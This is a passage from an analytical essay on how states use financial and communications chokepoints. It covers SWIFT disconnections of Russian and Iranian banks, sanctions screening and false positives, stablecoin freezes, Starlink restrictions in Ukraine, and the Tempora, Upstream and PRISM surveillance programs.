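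Jiao and Wei use Russian customs records of individual shipments. The records for 2016 and 2017 name the bank behind most transactions, and nearly 90 percent of firms used only one bank for their trade with a given country. Jiao and Wei therefore assign each firm to its main bank in 2017 and follow its trade from January 2020 to December 2023. They compare trade in the same product, with the same country, in the same month, between clients of disconnected banks and clients of other banks. This removes the effect of export bans and tariffs, which affected both groups alike. They also estimate the effect of the Western banks in Russia, such as Citi and Deutsche Bank, most of which chose to leave or shrink without a government order.

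| Estimated change in trade | Imports from the West | Imports from elsewhere | Exports to the West | Exports to elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First SWIFT round | −24% | −8% | −19% | 0 |
| Second SWIFT round | −37% | +6% | −17% | −7% |
| Western banks' exit | −49% | −27% | −23% | −13% |

The banks' departure did more harm than either round of disconnections. Jiao and Wei's estimates by country add up to about $26 billion a year in lost imports from the two rounds together, and $40 billion from the banks' departure. These sums probably overstate Russia's loss, because the method compares firms with one another. If an importer at a connected bank took over a rival's business, the rival's loss counts in full even though Russia still got the goods. Jiao and Wei find that trade with non-Western countries suffered less where firms could settle in yuan.

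The SWIFT rows have a more serious problem. All seven banks in the first round were also under an EU asset freeze by 8 April 2022, three of them since February, and the main regression has no separate term for the freeze. The estimates therefore measure what happened to the clients of heavily sanctioned banks, and an unknown part of that is due to the SWIFT cutoff.

*The Effects of Sanctions on Russian Banks in TARGET2 Transactions Data* (Drott, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2024) estimates the effect of each measure separately, which is possible because the banks came under different measures on different dates. It uses daily flows to and from Russian banks' accounts in TARGET2, then the euro area's main system for settling payments between banks, from January 2021 to March 2023. Exclusion from SWIFT reduced inflows by more than 99.9 percent, an asset freeze by 99.2 percent and a capital-market ban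 by 88 percent.

Drott and colleagues conclude that exclusion from SWIFT has the largest effect. Their estimates support this, but the difference between 99.2 and 99.9 percent hardly matters to a bank. The ranking is also fragile, because the asset freeze reduces outflows slightly more than SWIFT exclusion does when they repeat the analysis on pairs of accounts. Payments had already fallen by about 99 percent in the days between the announcement and the cut-off, when the targeted banks could still send messages. Banks abroad had evidently stopped dealing with them before they had to. This supports an argument in Good Authority's *Banning Russia from SWIFT is a big deal* that disconnection works partly as a signal, because banks elsewhere fear becoming the next target.

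The study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute directly examines correspondent relationships in several countries up to 2025. Among banks that report at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 percent before sanctions to 28 percent after, and the share with a euro correspondent fell from 85 to 22 percent. The true decline may be larger, because a bank that lost every correspondent would drop out of these figures. Sanctioned banks even lost some correspondents in yuan. In the most heavily sanctioned countries, unsanctioned banks lost connections too. Drott and colleagues found little such spillover in euro payments, but their data end in early 2023, and correspondents may have grown more cautious since.

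The studies show that sanctions can nearly stop a bank's direct payments in a major currency, but not that the messaging ban itself causes this. Most of the damage seems to come from foreign banks closing accounts or refusing business, and disconnection from SWIFT gives them one more reason to do so.

### What the denial achieved

Iran offers better evidence than Russia that disconnection can succeed politically. It accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, and it had bargained specifically for its banks to be reconnected to SWIFT, which is good evidence that disconnection hurt. But the oil embargo was also hurting Iran, Iranians had elected a president in 2013 who promised to seek relief from sanctions, and the United States had dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. The second disconnection came with much broader demands. Iran began to exceed the agreement's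 limits in 2019, and Trump's first term ended without a new agreement.

The 2014 threat against Russia did not reverse the annexation of Crimea, and the prospect of heavier sanctions did not prevent the invasion in 2022. The war was still going on in late 2026. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, argues in EEAS's *21st package of sanctions* that Russia will negotiate only under pressure and that sanctions add to that pressure. She may be right, but her claim is hard to test because the pressure has not yet produced a settlement.

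A more modest, economic aim is to make the war harder to finance. In its July 2026 announcement, the European Commission claimed that sanctions had "effectively cut Russia off from the global financial system" and that Russia had used up more than two-thirds of its sovereign wealth fund's liquid assets. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's proposal, four months later, to disconnect another 60 banks. Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil-fuel exports in October 2026, up 14 percent in a month because of the energy crisis in the Middle East, according to figures quoted in Adevărul's *Flota-fantomă, băncile și criptomonedele* (2026). Cătălin Buciumeanu, a sanctions expert interviewed there, argues that exports continue at lower margins than before the war. On that view, exclusion works like a tax on trade, which a government can bear for a long time.

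### What a cut-off costs the controller

A disconnection is public from the start. The EU publishes the names of the banks and the date they will be cut off, and in 2022 it gave the first seven about eleven days' notice. This notice gives a bank time to move money and its customers time to change banks. Jiao and Wei find signs that trade by Sberbank's clients was falling before the bank's disconnection took effect.

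EU sanctions need unanimous approval, which can also delay a cut-off. The Commission had planned the 20th sanctions package for 24 February 2026, but Hungary and Slovakia vetoed it in a dispute with Ukraine over repairs to a pipeline that supplies them with Russian oil. The EU adopted it on 23 April, after the oil started flowing again, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Hungary and Slovakia blocked this EU sanctions package for months* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico. The US Treasury can bar a bank from dollar clearing without any foreign government's consent, which is another reason dollar clearing is the more usable chokepoint.

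Exclusion also makes substitutes worth using. In 2021 the dollar or euro offered the shortest payment route from Belarusian banks to more than 80 percent of foreign institutions, and the yuan almost never did. By 2025 the dollar or euro offered the shortest route in fewer than half of cases, and the yuan in about a fifth. Outside the heavily sanctioned countries, however, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point, so there has been no general move away from the dollar.

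The EU now also tries to suppress the substitutes for SWIFT. In July 2026 it banned dealings with a Kyrgyz bank linked to SPFS, as The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up Russian sanctions as largest listings package targets crypto, banks* reports. It also lifted sanctions on Azerbaijan's Yelo Bank after the bank disconnected from Russian systems. Foreign banks that connect to those systems therefore risk losing access to the European market.

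Finally, cutting a bank off from SWIFT reduces what the controller can see. The bank's messages no longer enter the archive that the US Treasury searches, and a payment arranged over SPFS or settled in cash leaves no trace there. Some activity remains visible because excluded parties often return through intermediaries. Iran's exchange houses work through thousands of front companies, chiefly in Dubai and Hong Kong, and in November 2026 the Treasury's financial-crimes unit identified about $14.7 billion of activity since January 2025 that might belong to this network. The volume appeared to decline over the period. Steptoe reports that the unit saw this as a possible sign of disruption, but it could also mean that the money had moved to channels that American authorities cannot see.

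## How surveillance chooses the target of a cut-off: sanctions lists, stablecoins and Starlink

A controller that can both watch a hub and block its users can do the two in a loop. It observes the flows, identifies a target and cuts off its access, then watches where the traffic goes next and adds the new route to its list. Sanctions lists, dollar-pegged tokens and satellite internet all work this way. In each, blocking someone is fairly easy, but establishing who owns which account is harder.

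### From payment records to a listing

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, maintains the main American sanctions list. Its investigators look for evidence that someone meets the criteria in an executive order, such as financing a terrorist group or acting for a company already on the list. Much of their material is financial, including suspicious activity reports, of which American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in fiscal year 2023. Investigators can combine these reports with leads from the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, company registers, shipping records and classified intelligence.

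The investigators assemble an evidence file, which government lawyers review before OFAC announces the listing. The standard of proof is far lower than in a criminal trial. OFAC needs only reason to believe that the target meets the criteria, and the file may contain hearsay, news articles and secret material that the target never sees. OFAC normally gives no warning, because the target could then move money before the listing. A listed person can ask for removal afterwards.

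The published entry contains details that a computer can match, such as aliases, dates of birth, passport numbers, ship numbers and, since 2018, cryptocurrency addresses. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to the listed person. They must do the same for any company in which listed people own half or more, even if the company isn't on the list. A bank therefore has to find out who owns its corporate customers.

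The evidence behind a listing can also be wrong. In November 2001, the Treasury listed al-Barakaat, then Somalia's largest money-transfer company, as a source of funds for al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission's staff later reported that the FBI had examined the company's records and could not substantiate the link. By then the Treasury had taken some people and offices off its list, but the business had collapsed.

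### Why most flags are wrong

Banks compare their customers and payments with the sanctions list, using software that allows for variant spellings. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to true targets, and its software catches 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It produces 95 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so even with software this accurate, a flagged customer has less than a one-in-eleven chance of being a target.

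In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that belong to targets, *t* the share of targets the test catches, and *f* the share of other accounts it wrongly flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

*t·b* / (*t·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

Because *b* is so small here (0.0001), the result depends almost entirely on *f*. The table shows what happens when the bank changes one thing at a time.

| Test | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
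|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches every target | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Adds a second, independent test of equal quality | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| Original test, used only on 1,000 accounts linked to suspects, 50 of them targets | 48 | 1 | 98% |

Copying more traffic doesn't by itself improve these numbers. Cutting off only the right targets requires a second kind of evidence or a much narrower starting point. The last row roughly matches the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, whose analysts must begin with a suspect. But this approach makes the bank miss the half of the targets who have no visible link to anyone already under suspicion.

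The second test also has to be independent, because checking the same name against another copy of the list will flag the same innocent people again. In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report warned that his name matched one on OFAC's list. The credit bureau, TransUnion, had compared only first and last names. His lawsuit, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2021, covered 8,185 people whose files contained such warnings. Comparing dates of birth would have cleared many of them with little extra work.

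### Why banks refuse more customers than they have to

A bank can investigate each flag or refuse the customer. An investigation costs money and may be inconclusive. American sanctions law also encourages refusal, because OFAC can penalise a bank that did not know it was dealing with a listed person. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

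In the example above, a flagged customer has a 9 percent chance of being a target. If only one missed target in a hundred leads to the maximum fixed penalty, the expected penalty is about $330 per flagged customer, which could easily exceed the yearly profit on a small account. In that case, the bank does better by turning away all eleven flagged customers, even though ten of them are innocent. Bad publicity and the cost of investigators and lawyers, which this estimate leaves out, give the bank more reason to turn them away.

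Charities working in conflict zones are among the most affected. A 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, found that two-thirds of US nonprofits working abroad had trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers and extra demands for documents. Around 40 percent said they sometimes carried cash instead. Excessive refusals therefore also harm whoever monitors payments, because money carried as cash bypasses searchable bank records.

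Over-compliance also extends American sanctions to places where they have no legal force. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that European banks sometimes close the accounts of people under US sanctions. No European law requires this. Firms abroad over-comply because they worry about their own access to the dollar, as with SWIFT's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018.

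### Stablecoins: a public ledger and a single issuer

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it at the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. They are unusually well suited to both the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Every transfer appears on a public ledger, so anyone can watch without a subpoena, and the issuer's software controls every token, wherever its holder lives.

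The ledger shows addresses, which are long strings of characters, but no names. Tracing firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs group addresses that probably have the same owner. For example, an exchange usually gives each customer a personal address for deposits, so if two addresses pay into the same one, the same person probably controls both. The exchange has usually checked that customer's identity, and police can demand the name. If nobody in the chain of payments has used such an exchange, tracing may show that one person made a hundred payments but not who that person is.

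To freeze an address, the issuer calls a function in the token's *contract*, the program on the ledger that records balances. Tether's function on Ethereum, addBlackList, adds the address to a list, and the contract rejects any transfer from an address on that list. The owner still holds the key to the address but can no longer use it to move the tokens. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue replacements to a victim or a government.

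BlockSec, a security firm that monitors these calls, counted about $1.26 billion frozen by Tether in 2025, at some 4,160 addresses. In February 2026 Tether put its total since launch at about $4.2 billion, including $3.5 billion frozen in 2023 or later. AMLBot, a compliance firm, found that Circle froze $109 million in USDC between 2023 and 2025, while Tether froze $3.3 billion in USDT. USDT is the larger token, but policy probably explains much of the gap, since Circle generally waits for a legal order while Tether also acts on requests from police. Tether's freezes in 2025 still amounted to less than 1 percent of the USDT in circulation.

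There seems to be no public figure for the usual time between a crime and a stablecoin freeze. The delay depends mostly on when a victim notices and whom the police contact. The last step can be measured because a Tether freeze needs several signatures. One signatory proposes the freeze in a public transaction, and it takes effect only after others approve. In one case in AMLBot's 2025 analysis, the gap between proposal and approval was 44 minutes. AMLBot calculated that owners had moved about $78 million out of addresses during such gaps since 2017. On the Tron ledger, owners moved money out of only about 5 percent of the targeted addresses in this way, so most either weren't watching or couldn't react in time.

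Thieves can also swap into a currency that no issuer controls. When North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, most of it was in ether, which nobody can freeze. Tether reported freezing about $181,000 linked to the theft. Tracing firms followed much of the rest from address to address but could not stop it.

Mistaken freezes are hard to count because issuers rarely publish their reasons. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether over roughly $44.7 million frozen at the request of Bulgarian police, arguing that the police had bypassed the formal procedure for requests between countries. Even if that is true, it does not show that the money was clean. A clearer error followed OFAC's 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments. Someone used it to send small sums to celebrities' known addresses. Aave,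 a lending service, then blocked some of the recipients from its website because its screening software treated the incoming payments as suspicious. A person can't refuse an incoming transfer on these ledgers, so receiving money from a bad address is weak evidence of wrongdoing.

The Russian crypto exchange Garantex went through a full cycle of sanctions, evasion and renewed sanctions. OFAC listed it in April 2022, and according to American prosecutors it began changing its main wallet addresses daily so that other exchanges would not recognise them. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million of its stablecoin held by Garantex, and American, German and Finnish authorities seized the exchange's websites. Garantex's staff moved customers to a new exchange, Grinex, and compensated them in A7A5, a rouble-pegged token issued in Kyrgyzstan. Tracing firms noticed the transfers, and OFAC listed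 Grinex in August 2025.

Chainalysis later counted more than $93 billion in A7A5 transfers in under a year, though such totals count the same token each time it moves. After the cut-off and the switch to A7A5, Tether could no longer block the money, but it and other outsiders can still see most of the activity because A7A5 runs on public ledgers. A bank that loses access to SWIFT, by contrast, usually becomes harder to watch.

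### Starlink: location without identity

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, divides the ground into hexagonal cells. SpaceX has to know which cell a terminal is in to connect it, so it learns every user's location by providing the service. It can switch off a whole cell, a particular account, or any terminal moving faster than a set speed. But it can't tell who is using a terminal from its location alone, and near a front line the two armies may be a few kilometres apart.

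In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that in 2022 Musk had told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, leaving Ukrainian drone submarines without a connection as they approached the Russian fleet. Musk replied that the service there had never been on. According to Snopes (2023), Isaacson then corrected his account. He now said that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea and asked Musk to enable it for the attack, and that Musk refused. The best-supported account is therefore that Musk declined to extend the service, although the correction may rest largely on his own word.

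Musk said he declined to provide Starlink service in Crimea because he feared his company would be complicit in a major act of war, DW reported. He later said that US sanctions barred service there without government approval, which the Treasury had not confirmed when Snopes covered the claim. Either way, the attack could not go ahead with Starlink, so declining to turn on service had much the same effect as cutting it off.

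The evidence of an actual shutdown is better further north. Three people told Reuters that in late September 2022 Musk ordered coverage cut in areas that included Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. The Reuters investigation, carried by Mint as *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, also quotes a Ukrainian military official who blamed the outage for a failed encirclement at Beryslav, which Ukraine later took. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without naming an error. If the account is right, the order cut off everyone in the selected cells, and the people there who depended on Starlink were mostly Ukrainian troops.

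**Telling users apart.** The United States has sometimes identified Starlink users itself. Former officials told Reuters that the Biden administration used intelligence to identify terminals that had reached Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen through intermediaries, and asked SpaceX to find and deactivate them. At least some went offline, according to Hindustan Times' *Biden, Trump administrations asked Musk to alter Starlink service in Ukraine*. In 2019 Farrell and Newman expected Washington to have few ways to make internet companies exclude anyone. Here, asking apparently worked, though SpaceX also has about $22 billion in federal contracts.

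The problem was larger in Ukraine. SpaceX did not provide service in Russia, but it kept coverage on across much of the occupied territory, partly because Ukraine wanted it for its own forces. Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that Russian troops were using Starlink at fixed positions by the end of 2023. Turning off whole coverage cells would have cut off both armies.

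Before it used Starlink on drones, Russia fitted attack drones with mobile modems and Ukrainian SIM cards, according to Meduza (2026), and Ukraine responded by disabling SIM cards that moved at high speed. In the autumn of 2025 a Russian drone unit began fitting cheap fixed-wing drones with Starlink terminals instead. On 26 January 2026, one circled over Kyiv for several hours. By the end of the month Ukraine had arranged to block any terminal moving faster than 90 kilometres an hour, The Insider reports. Speed was a useful sign of a Russian drone because few legitimate users travelled that fast, although Ukraine's own drones also did.

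### The terminal registration of February 2026

Ukraine then made blocking the default. Under rules in force from 2 February, a terminal works anywhere in Ukraine only if it is on a *whitelist* that the government compiles and SpaceX enforces. UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals* reports that civilians register with one visit to a local service centre, businesses register online, and soldiers register through DELTA, the army's secure system, without having to hand over their account details.

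A whitelist avoids much of the difficulty in the bank example because legitimate users have to identify themselves, so the controller no longer has to find a few enemies among many ordinary users. Mistakes still happen, but they first affect people who can correct them. At first the government updated the list only once a day, and some units that had not yet registered lost their connection. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that one Ukrainian officer said two of her combat positions lost communication. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, cites a Ukrainian defence adviser who said that most users had registered in time and that the army had no serious problems.

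The cut-off on 4 and 5 February disrupted Russian communications. Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75 percent and in March was still at 25 to 30 percent of its earlier level, according to UNIAN's *После отключения терминалов Starlink для РФ трафик резко упал*, which cites the network analyst Doug Madory and data from the internet company Cloudflare. The figure covers all users, including Ukrainians who had not registered, so it doesn't mean Russians had generated three-quarters of the traffic.

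The effect on the fighting is less certain. The same defence adviser called the cut-off a catastrophe for the Russians and said that assaults had stopped in many areas. Front-line officers interviewed for The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* were more cautious. One said that attacks had slowed, while the chief of staff of Ukraine's Azov Corps had noticed no change. The adviser and the officers were all speaking in the first hours of the cut-off. A week later, Kyiv Post cited reports that Russian infantry assaults had fallen by 20 to 30 percent, but Russian troops were also having trouble with the messaging service Telegram at the time.

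Ukrainian forces also recaptured ground. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that the block had likely helped, but it also credited poor weather and earlier infiltration of Russian positions. The loss of Starlink was probably most serious for long-range drones. Ilya Abishev, a military analyst at the BBC's Russian service, told The Moscow Times that the shutdown deprived Russia of Starlink-linked targeting for medium- and long-range attack drones. Ground units went back to radios and laid cables, but these were worse substitutes, and Ukrainian drones attacked the cables.

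Within weeks, Russian agents were regaining access to Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. Moroziuk's *2 Ukrainians detained for registering Starlink terminals for Russian soldiers* reports that a couple arrested in February had been offered $30 per terminal. UA.News' *Two Ukrainians registered Starlink accounts for Russian military personnel* reports that two men in later cases received $150 and $200. A few criminal cases don't establish a market price, but a fivefold increase would fit a real shortage. Russia also blackmailed the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals, according to Fakty's *Аналитики привели доказательства того, что Россия не смогла обойти блокировку Starlink* (2026).

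The largest known scheme came to light in July. Interfax-Ukraine's *СБУ затримала у Дніпрі агента РФ* reports that, according to Ukraine's security service, one man in Dnipro had used front men's details to verify more than 1,000 terminals for Russia at post offices. Once the authorities had caught him, the registration records allowed them to block all the terminals. The records had not led them to him, although so many registrations by one organiser should have left a pattern. The scheme also casts doubt on the conclusion some analysts drew in March from the traffic figures, that Russia had failed to get around the block.

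### When Ukraine became the target

Starlink also had to identify Ukraine's military users to exempt them from its speed limit. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) explains that special accounts identify them and lift the restriction. Many of these accounts belong to Starshield, the version of the service for governments and armed forces. Starlink could use the same accounts to slow Ukraine's army without slowing anyone else.

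On the night of 14 October 2026, terminals in Ukraine with Starshield accounts began to lose their connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the unit and the drone. Two American officials and a Western official said in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* that the order came from inside the White House. A senior US official said the president had made no such request. Donald Trump was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but Starlink had never been available to Ukraine for attacks inside Russia. The limits applied over Ukrainian territory, where they hampered strikes on Russian supply lines and the interception of incoming drones.

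Normal speeds returned on 24 October. According to Zoria (2026), in *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, Musk had first said that the US government decides any limits on Starshield, but now wrote that SpaceX had enforced its own terms. These statements are hard to reconcile and leave it unclear whether Ukraine should appeal to SpaceX or to the US government.

In November, Volodymyr Zelensky said that a speed limit of 161 kilometres an hour was back over the occupied territories. SpaceX denied any change and, by his account, told Ukraine's defence ministry that the problem was technical. A limit like this is easier to deny than a disconnection from SWIFT, because from the ground it looks much like a faulty connection. In The Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, Zelensky said that Ukraine now tests the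 service every day in different parts of the front, and he cited the repeated results as evidence that the failures were not isolated.

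## Collecting communications at cables and platforms: Tempora, Upstream and PRISM

An email from Nairobi to Toronto may cross an undersea fibre cable, pass through the network of a *backbone carrier* (a company such as AT&T that moves traffic between other networks), and end up on a server belonging to a service provider such as Google or Microsoft. An intelligence agency can collect it at any of these points. Much of what outsiders know about this collection comes from documents that Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013, which described a program for each point. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, copied traffic from cables through Tempora. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected from backbone carriers through Upstream and from service providers through PRISM.

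| | Fibre cable (Tempora) | Backbone carrier (Upstream) | Provider's servers (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency receives | All traffic on the chosen links | Passing messages to or from a target | Messages in a target's account |
| Messages sent before the targeting began | Only those the agency has stored | None | Whatever the provider has kept |
| Content encrypted between user and provider | Usually unreadable | Usually unreadable | Readable if the provider holds the keys |

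### How Tempora worked

GCHQ attached its equipment where transatlantic cables come ashore in Britain. A splitter in an optical fibre can send part of the light down a second fibre, giving the agency a complete copy of the traffic without disturbing the original. GCHQ had taps on more than 200 cables in 2012 and could process data from at least 46 at a time, according to Rappler's summary of the Guardian's first report on the documents.

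Those "cables" were probably single channels within cables, since GCHQ could hardly have tapped two-thirds of the world's 300 or so intercontinental cables from Britain. The Guardian also gave the speed of each link as 10 gigabits per second. Two hundred such links carry at most 21.6 petabytes a day, close to the 20 petabytes reported in EUobserver's *UK spy scheme said to be larger than Prism*. The 46 links that GCHQ could process at once would carry up to 5 petabytes a day.

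GCHQ's computers then discarded bulky traffic of little interest, such as film downloads. According to the documents, this cut the volume by about 30 percent, which would leave 3.5 petabytes a day. GCHQ kept content for three days and metadata for thirty. At full capacity, three days of content would take up about 10 petabytes, and thirty days more than 100.

Metadata takes up far less space than content. The documents mention 600 million "telephone events" a day. If each was the record of a call or text, a month of them would come to 18 billion records, which at 200 bytes each would fit on one large hard disk. An analyst who learned of a new suspect could therefore look up what the person had written in the past three days and whom they had contacted in the past month.

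The computers searched this store for messages that matched *selectors*, mostly identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. GCHQ had about 40,000 selectors in the system and the NSA had 31,000. By May 2012, about 300 British and 250 American analysts were working through the results.

The British government has neither confirmed nor denied that Tempora exists, but it has acknowledged the method. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) described how GCHQ chooses which links to access, filters what they carry, and selects a small part for analysts to read. More detail emerged when the government defended its surveillance law before the European Court of Human Rights.

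| Stage | Disclosed documents | Official account |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Over 200 links, at least 46 processed at once | Confirmed, but the number of links is secret |
| Discarding | Volume falls by about 30% | Confirmed, without a figure |
| Storage | Content 3 days, metadata 30 days | Content a few days, metadata up to several months |
| Selection | About 71,000 British and American selectors | Confirmed, without a figure |
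| Reading | About 550 analysts | Thousands of items a day, exact number secret |

The committee stressed that GCHQ accesses only a very small percentage of the roughly 100,000 *bearers*, or communications links, that make up the internet's core. If the 46 links in the documents were bearers, that would be about 0.05 percent. The committee concluded that such limited access couldn't realistically count as blanket interception, a conclusion that Just Security calls problematic. The percentage is a poor measure of how many people GCHQ can watch, because GCHQ doesn't choose links at random, and a few well-chosen ones could carry most of what some people send abroad.

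According to the Intelligence and Security Committee, GCHQ searches by selector but also runs a second kind of search that combines many criteria to find the messages most likely to matter, and analysts rank these results before opening any. GCHQ uses this second search to look for people it has never heard of, which the US Treasury is not allowed to do with SWIFT's bank messages.

### Upstream and PRISM

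The NSA runs Upstream and PRISM under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a 2008 provision that lets the government compel American companies to help it monitor foreigners abroad. Once a year, a special court reviews the categories of intelligence the agencies want and the procedures they will follow, but it does not approve individual targets.

Under PRISM, the government sends a provider a selector, such as an email address, and the provider must hand over the messages sent to and from it. One of the leaked slides described collection "directly from the servers" of companies including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and many readers concluded that the NSA could browse those servers freely. The companies denied this. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied PRISM in 2014 and described a system of compulsory requests for messages linked to particular selectors.

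Upstream collects messages as they cross a carrier's network. Equipment on the network filters out purely domestic messages as far as it can, then keeps any remaining messages that match a selector. The NSA receives only the matches, but the equipment has to examine everyone else's messages to find them, so privacy groups regard Upstream as a mass search.

PRISM produced far more communications than Upstream. According to a 2011 surveillance court opinion, the NSA collected more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 91 percent of them from providers. Providers already sort messages by account, so they can supply one person's correspondence without anyone having to reassemble it from passing traffic.

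**The number of targets.** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025. That is a fifth more than in 2024, and 2.7 times the 2017 figure of 129,080 reported in HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. ODNI says the law doesn't permit bulk collection, since analysts must justify each selector in writing. The test is fairly broad, though. An analyst must reasonably believe that the user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, send or receive foreign intelligence, but doesn't have to suspect a crime. A target can also be an organisation.

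The database also holds messages from Americans who write to a target, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Some of the decline may be due to searches that were not counted. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* cites press reports of an unpublished court ruling that criticised the agencies for using filter tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The article is an advocate's account, and we can't know how many searches the agencies left out unless the ruling is published.

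**The lapse of 2026.** A group in Congress wanted to require a warrant for these searches, but intelligence officials objected that this would make the database less effective. Congress passed two short extensions in April, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports, and let Section 702 expire on 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continued because existing court orders, and the government's instructions to companies under them, remain valid until they run out. The court reportedly approved the latest set in March 2026, for one year.

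A company that refuses to comply in the meantime risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) argued that they wanted to act before a new Democratic majority could reform the program. Congress had not decided by 18 November.

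Without a renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after 17 March 2027, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Such orders covered only 606 targets in 2025. The NSA could still tap cables abroad on the president's authority, but it would lose the power to make American providers hand over hundreds of thousands of accounts. Farrell and Newman treat domestic institutions as a condition for the panopticon effect, and the lapse shows how much of this capability depends on one statute.

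### What reviewers found about usefulness

In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, reviewed two NSA programs and came to nearly opposite conclusions about them.

One was a bulk program under which American carriers gave the NSA records of their customers' calls every day, without the content. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which these records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Congress ended the program in 2015. Under its replacement, the carriers kept the records and the NSA could request those of particular numbers and their contacts. A later study by the board found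 that this version cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI new information only twice. The NSA shut it down in 2019.

The board judged Section 702 to be valuable. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism drew on it, and in about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, the authorities first learned of a terrorist or plot through it. In September 2009, for example, the NSA was monitoring an email address in Pakistan used by al-Qaeda when someone wrote to it for urgent advice on mixing explosives. The FBI traced the message to Najibullah Zazi in Colorado, who was planning to bomb the New York subway. Critics have pointed out that British investigators already knew of the address, so an individual court order might have worked just as well.

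The contrast makes sense given the problem of false alarms discussed earlier. Section 702 collection starts with an address that someone has already linked to a foreign intelligence question, and it provides content, which can reveal a plan. The call records covered nearly everyone and produced lists of numbers for the FBI to investigate, many of which it already knew about. However, the US government's preferred statistic, that over 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702, measures only how often analysts use the material, not what they could have learned in other ways.

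British bulk interception is harder to classify, since it collects indiscriminately from a link but also yields content. In the documents, GCHQ claimed that it had led to the arrest of a terrorist cell and of three people in London who were planning attacks before the 2012 Olympics. David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined it in 2016 with a small security-cleared team. Just under half of all GCHQ's intelligence reports, and more than half of those on terrorism, used data from bulk interception. Anderson's team also examined, in some sixty case studies, whether other methods could have produced the same results. They concluded that the alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive, and that bulk interception was vital.

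Anderson's conclusion is better evidence than a count of reports, because his team considered alternatives. But the agencies supplied the case studies, and nobody outside government can check most of them. The available evidence does not justify extending the American verdict on call records to all bulk collection.

### Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

After the Snowden disclosures, campaign groups and journalists challenged British interception at the European Court of Human Rights. The court's Grand Chamber ruled on 25 May 2021 that bulk interception does not in itself violate the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges held that states may decide they need it to find threats they don't yet know about, but must have "end-to-end safeguards" at every stage, from the choice of links to the reading of messages.

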